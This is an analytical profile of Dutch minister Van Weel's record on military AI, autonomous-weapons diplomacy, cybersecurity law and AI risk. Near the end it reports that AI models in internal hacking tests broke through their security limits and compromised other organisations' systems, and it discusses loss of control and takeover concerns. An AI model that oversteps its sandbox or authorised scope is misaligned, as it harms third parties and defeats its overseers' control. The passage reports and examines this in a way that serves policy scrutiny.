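Taken literally, Van Weel's condition could also be stricter than Dutch policy. If people must "always" interact with a weapon at the moment it attacks, every weapon that fires without further intervention is unacceptable, including the swarm defence he had argued for in 2021. He probably meant neither extreme. On 15 December 2025 he and the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, signed a letter to parliament that used the usual formula, "human judgement and control" (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2025).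 In Eindhoven he was most likely simplifying for a general audience, but he left out the most important part of the Dutch position.

### The questions he left open

By 2025 Van Weel had begun to speak about losing control of AI, the clearest change in his views since 2021. In Eindhoven he mentioned future autonomous systems that might "take over critical infrastructure or produce biochemical weapons". He then asked, without answering, whether humans would remain in control, whether "we" were building something and would later lose control of it, and who would be responsible for life-and-death decisions.

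Part of the change may come from his new role and audience. In 2021 he was promoting a NATO strategy to a Washington think tank, and in 2025 he was a foreign minister at a conference about trust in AI. AI had also advanced a great deal by then. He warned against too much regulation on both occasions.

His government had already partly answered the question about responsibility. In its 2024 submission, it stated that countries are responsible for unlawful acts by the autonomous weapons they use, and that individuals who played a role in a weapon's life cycle may face civil claims or prosecution. The draft text in Geneva also ruled out transferring responsibility to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). Neither text settles who is to blame when everyone involved acted reasonably.

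He addressed loss of control only by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. He said the bomb had a decisive test, after which governments could make decisions, whereas AI keeps developing and its ultimate consequences are unclear. He concluded that officials and technical experts must keep consulting each other. The comparison could equally support setting limits early, because no single event will mark the time for governments to act. Van Weel came close to this view in 2021, when he regretted that regulation comes only after the "broad use and misuse of technology".

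He was more definite about Europe's dependence on the United States and China. He said that both see AI as a path to global dominance and that Europe depends heavily on them "at all levels of the AI value chain". He wanted Europe to develop more AI, including through a network of 20 AI factories, one of them in Groningen. The phrase "all levels" goes too far, because Europe has some leverage in chipmaking through ASML, a Dutch company he praised a little later, whose machines make the most advanced chips.

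### REAIM and the UN talks

Van Weel cited REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), an international discussion, as evidence that the Netherlands had seen the need for safeguards early. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in 2023, when he was still at NATO. According to his letter to parliament, 61 countries backed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. A third summit followed in Spain in February 2026.

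The two countries also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where their 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A second resolution, in November 2025, called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Many participants at those talks worried that AI was speeding up combat decisions and leaving less time for human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

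None of these texts bans a weapon. Countries negotiate bans separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 members can block an agreement. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired its expert group from 2024 to 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down", but noted record support for negotiating binding rules.

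On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven countries, including Belgium but not the Netherlands, had formally proposed opening negotiations. Van Weel was justice minister by then.

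The Dutch preference for this forum makes sense because an agreement matters most if the countries that build and use these weapons take part. The letter Van Weel signed in 2025 reflects the same reasoning. But the forum also gives those countries a veto. Some observers now want a treaty outside the convention, which willing states could sign without Russia or the United States. Van Weel made a good case for such a treaty in Eindhoven, perhaps without intending to. When an audience member asked why the Netherlands should follow rules that others ignore, he replied that the alternative was a "race to the bottom", and that ethical standards were what distinguished the Netherlands from adversaries such as Russia.

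## Minister in two cabinets, 2024–2026

Van Weel has run three ministries in less than two and a half years, largely because ministers from other parties kept leaving. On 3 June 2025 Geert Wilders's radical-right PVV, the largest of the four parties in the Schoof cabinet, quit the cabinet over asylum policy. Its asylum minister, Marjolein Faber, resigned, and Van Weel took over her portfolio as well as his own.

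In August, Foreign Minister Caspar Veldkamp resigned because the cabinet would not agree to further measures against Israel. His party, the centrist NSC, left with him, and the remaining two parties had to fill every post. On 5 September Van Weel moved to Foreign Affairs, kept the asylum portfolio and handed Justice and Security to Foort van Oosten, a fellow VVD member.

After elections in October 2025, Rob Jetten of the liberal party D66 formed a cabinet with the Christian democratic CDA and the VVD, and Van Weel returned to Justice and Security in February 2026. He had spent under six months at Foreign Affairs and about eight at Asylum. The previous cabinet was a caretaker government throughout that time, which by convention leaves disputed new policy to its successor, so his record in those two posts is limited.

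### Protest, antisemitism, asylum and Gaza

In an August 2024 interview, Van Weel said he wanted to see whether the government could set limits within the right to protest. He cited the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, which had repeatedly blocked a motorway. Human rights groups object that disruption is part of the right. The European Court of Human Rights protects peaceful protests that hold up traffic, but in 2015 it upheld the convictions of Lithuanian farmers who had blocked main roads for about two days. Some limits were therefore legally possible, though a general ban on blockades would go further than that judgment.

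Van Weel was preparing a plan against antisemitism when, in November 2024, groups in Amsterdam attacked supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. He delayed the plan by a week to add new suggestions. It provided €4.5 million a year and a task force on the safety of Jewish citizens. The cabinet also repeated that it intended to restrict demonstrations, make the glorification of terrorism a crime and widen the grounds for revoking Dutch nationality. The last measure is the hardest to defend because the state can normally take Dutch nationality only from people who have a second one, so two people who commit the same offence could face different consequences depending on where their parents came from.

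As asylum minister, Van Weel inherited two of Faber's bills, which the House passed in July 2025. A late amendment made it a crime to be in the country illegally, and some MPs feared that a volunteer could face prosecution for giving an undocumented migrant a bowl of soup. Van Weel asked the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, to examine that risk.

He had been foreign minister for about two weeks when a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. He said the Netherlands would not support the report and would wait for the International Court of Justice to rule. A final judgment could take years, but the court held in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns of a serious risk. Waiting for the ruling therefore does not settle what the Netherlands should do in the meantime.

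As justice minister, he has also chosen to keep police data on cold cases despite a possible penalty. Old files can help solve a murder decades later, but they also contain details of witnesses and suspects who turned out to be innocent, so the law limits how long the police may keep them.

### Who answers for AI

In the Jetten cabinet, Willemijn Aerdts, State Secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty, is responsible for AI, rather than Van Weel. Aerdts is a junior minister at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate, and the task seems to have moved there with the change of government. *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) shows that an MP's questions of 6 February 2026 about autonomous AI assistants went to the interior ministry's state secretary, but Aerdts answered them in April.

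Van Weel is responsible for security. His ministry includes the NCTV, which analyses threats and coordinates the response, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warns organisations about weaknesses in their systems and helps them during serious incidents. He also answers to parliament for the police and the public prosecution service. But the interior ministry sets security standards for public bodies, and the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models.

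The signatures on the main documents largely follow this division.

| Date | Document | Signed or issued by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Analysis of AI and national security | The intelligence services AIVD and MIVD, and the NCTV |
| 29 April 2026 | Answers on autonomous AI assistants | Aerdts |
| 1 June 2026 | Answers on the AI model Mythos | Van Weel and Aerdts |
| 16 June 2026 | Answers on AI that outsmarts humans | Aerdts |
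| 24 September 2026 | Joint warning about AI and cyberattacks | Seven government bodies |
| 5 October 2026 | Answers on AI models that broke out of test environments | Aerdts |
| 26 October 2026 | Answers on the risks of advanced AI | Aerdts, also on behalf of Van Weel |
| November 2026 | Cybersecurity Assessment | NCTV |
| 30 November 2026 | Answers on AI-generated child abuse images | Van Weel, also on behalf of the state secretary |

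He is politically responsible for what the NCTV and NCSC publish, but their reports present his officials' conclusions and are not evidence of his own views. The House of Representatives has scheduled a debate with him and Aerdts for 10 December 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Online veiligheid en cybersecurity* (2026).

### Warnings about AI-driven attacks

On 10 September 2026 Van Weel told a cyber security fair in Utrecht that a digital disaster would happen sooner or later. He said taps could run dry, trains could stop and the emergency services could lose contact with each other. He called AI "an absolute gamechanger" in hybrid warfare, comparable to gunpowder or the steam engine (Van der Beek, 2026, *Minister Van Weel waarschuwt voor digitale ramp*). He had already used the steam engine comparison in 2021 to argue that armed forces could not do without AI.

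His main claim was that attackers, who had long used AI to choose targets and write phishing emails, were now using it to carry out attacks. Malware could contact an AI model during an attack, rewrite its own code and execute new commands. He said that Russia had used AI in an attack on the Polish electricity grid, and that Chinese state hackers had used advanced models against technology companies, financial institutions and governments.

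The NCTV's annual cybersecurity assessment, *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), supports most of this. Some of its wording is nearly identical to the speech's, so the speech probably drew on the agency's work. The NCTV was more cautious about AI, however. It found for the first time that attackers were demonstrably using AI, but added that it usually played a supporting role. Van der Beek's account of the speech does not make clear whether Van Weel meant that AI helped to write some code in the Polish example or that it ran the operation, which would be a much bigger change.

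Two weeks after the speech, seven bodies issued a joint warning, according to the NCSC's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*. Van Weel is responsible for four of them: the NCTV, the NCSC, the police and the prosecution service. The other three were the two intelligence services and the office of the government's chief information officer. All seven urged senior managers to get basic security in order, check whether their protection was still adequate and take signals about AI seriously. They also warned that attackers did not need the most advanced models. The announcement quotes the heads of the NCTV and the NCSC, but not Van Weel.

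Much of this advice would have applied ten years ago, but many organisations still have not followed it. The NCTV found that some lack basic protection and leave known flaws open even when hackers are already exploiting them and the NCSC has sent a warning. In the year to August 2026, hackers stole data on more than six million current and former customers of the telecoms company Odido. Other hackers gained access to staff data at the prison service, which is part of Van Weel's ministry. The true number of attacks is higher, since the Netherlands detects only a limited share of Chinese cyber operations against it.

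### Whether defenders can keep up

When the assessment came out on 6 November, a reporter asked Van Weel whether protection was still possible now that AI made weaknesses easier to exploit. He thought so, because AI also helps defenders find those weaknesses, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026). The NCTV partly agreed, writing that defensive AI might even become necessary as attacks speed up.

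This answer is incomplete, because finding a flaw does not fix it. Suppose a hospital installs updates 14 days after a flaw is published. It is safe if attackers need 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, but if AI cuts that time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 12 days, however quickly defenders found the flaw. Van Weel had made a similar point in Utrecht, where he said that the time available for updates was shrinking from weeks to days to hours, and that somebody still had to accept the update.

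The Cybersecurity Act is his most concrete contribution here. He defended the bill before two House committees on 23 March 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), and the act took effect on 15 August. It requires the organisations it covers to take security measures that match their risks, including incident plans and supplier checks, and to do more if new technology raises those risks. A hospital covered by the act could therefore have to install updates faster because of AI, without a new law.

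The act implements a European directive and missed the October 2024 deadline for doing so, which fell during Van Weel's first term at the ministry. It also does little for small businesses, the organisations that worry the NCTV most. They have fewer legal duties and get less government help than large providers of essential services, and the NCTV concluded that they cannot improve their security on their own.

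### The Mythos question

In April 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that unauthorised people might have gained access to Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Two MPs asked whether governments should get access too, to find and repair weaknesses before attackers did. Van Weel and Aerdts advised restraint in their reply of 1 June, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (2026). They argued that defenders can often find flaws without the most advanced models, that relying on Mythos would increase dependence on a foreign supplier, and that the government could organise AI-assisted searches without tying itself to one company.

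In mid-June, according to the NCTV, the American government temporarily barred Anthropic from giving foreign companies and individuals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This supported the argument about dependence, because a Dutch agency that had built its defences around either model would have suddenly lost access to it.

The argument that the best models are often unnecessary is weaker. The two ministers wrote that the gap between the best models and the rest might be smaller than news coverage suggested. They also cited leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence that much of a system's ability comes from the software around the model. Such code can show how a product works, but measuring how much each part contributes would require running different models inside the same software and comparing the results. Even if cheaper models catch up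 within months, a defender without the best one is at a disadvantage until then.

Their advice is also in tension with Van Weel's September speech, in which he urged organisations to use AI at the same speed and scale as attackers. The two positions are compatible if Dutch organisations can switch between several good models, but that takes preparation and money.

The MPs had asked for answers before a parliamentary hearing on 20 May. The ministers missed that date and said that some of the information had not arrived in time.

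### Police use and child abuse images

The Dutch police already use AI on a limited scale, in criminal investigations and against online crime. During a debate on the justice ministry's budget on 10 November 2026, Mathlouti and Struijs proposed in *Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen* (2026) that the government list these applications and report how much time and police capacity they save and how much they improve investigations. They also wanted a plan for responsibly extending the successful ones to the whole force.

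An inventory would be useful, but the motion does not explicitly cover how often the tools are wrong. A program that saves detectives a thousand hours may still not be worth using if it regularly points them to innocent people, and measuring the time saved would not show those errors.

AI-generated child abuse images are more clearly Van Weel's responsibility, because they are a matter of criminal law. Dutch law has covered realistic images of children who do not exist since 2002, so prosecutors do not have to identify a real victim. The growing number of generated images makes it harder for the police to work out which pictures show a real child in need of help. Van Weel (2026) replied to three D66 MPs on the subject on 30 November, in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Synhaeve, Mathlouti en El Boujdaini*. He also answered on behalf of the economics ministry's state secretary, since the policy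 also concerns the companies that make and distribute the software.

### Losing control of AI

In December 2024, during Van Weel's first months as minister, the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the NCTV published a joint analysis, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. They concluded that autonomous AI capable of gaining control over people was not a threat to national security for the time being, and called the chance that it would affect national security "very small". They expected the danger in the following years to come mainly from people who deliberately misuse AI. In his Eindhoven speech eleven months later, Van Weel raised the possibility of losing control of AI.

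In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during internal tests of their hacking skills, its models had broken through their security limits and compromised the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident weakens the assumption that the danger comes mainly from malicious users, since OpenAI had set its models a legitimate task and they used harmful methods to carry it out. It does not refute the 2024 rating, because a program that breaks into a company's computers has not gained control over people.

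Peter Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, raised this problem in September with five members of the government, including Van Weel. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), he asked whether they would revise the 2024 rating, and whether a planned law on the intelligence services could deal with a threat that nobody intended. Under the draft, the AIVD, the civilian service, would investigate people and organisations that seem dangerous because of their aims or activities. Nicolaï asked whom the service would investigate if an AI system began attacking Dutch infrastructure by itself.

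The draft may be broad enough for the AIVD, because running an unsafe test is an activity even if the company means no harm. Nicolaï's objection is stronger for the MIVD, the military service. One of the MIVD's tasks in the draft covers activities meant to harm the armed forces, which might not include an AI agent entering a military network by accident during a test.

Members of the House also asked about the escapes. El Boujdaini of D66 and Zwinkels of the CDA sent their questions to Aerdts alone, and Aerdts (2026) signed the reply, *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, without Van Weel. Chris Stoffer of the SGP, a conservative Protestant party, asked about warnings from Anthropic employees, one of whom saw a chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026) answered Stoffer also on behalf of Van Weel, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*,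 so Van Weel shares responsibility for that reply.

Before OpenAI published its account, a parliamentary committee had asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point it would halt development. Aerdts (2026) replied on 16 June, in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, that there is no point at which AI development becomes illegal. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Beyond that, she said, the cabinet would follow developments closely and adjust its policy to their effects. This is sensible for gradual changes, such as those in the job market, but would be too slow for an AI agent that causes harm within an afternoon.

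An independent institute that tests models could give the government earlier warning. In their June reply on Mythos, Van Weel and Aerdts wrote that officials were studying such an institute, modelled on the British AI Safety Institute, and would continue until September 2026. The Delta Institute, a Dutch organisation, was working on a similar idea as part of its AI Deltaplan, a set of proposals for strengthening AI in the Netherlands. Aerdts told parliament that the government had set aside no money for the plan.
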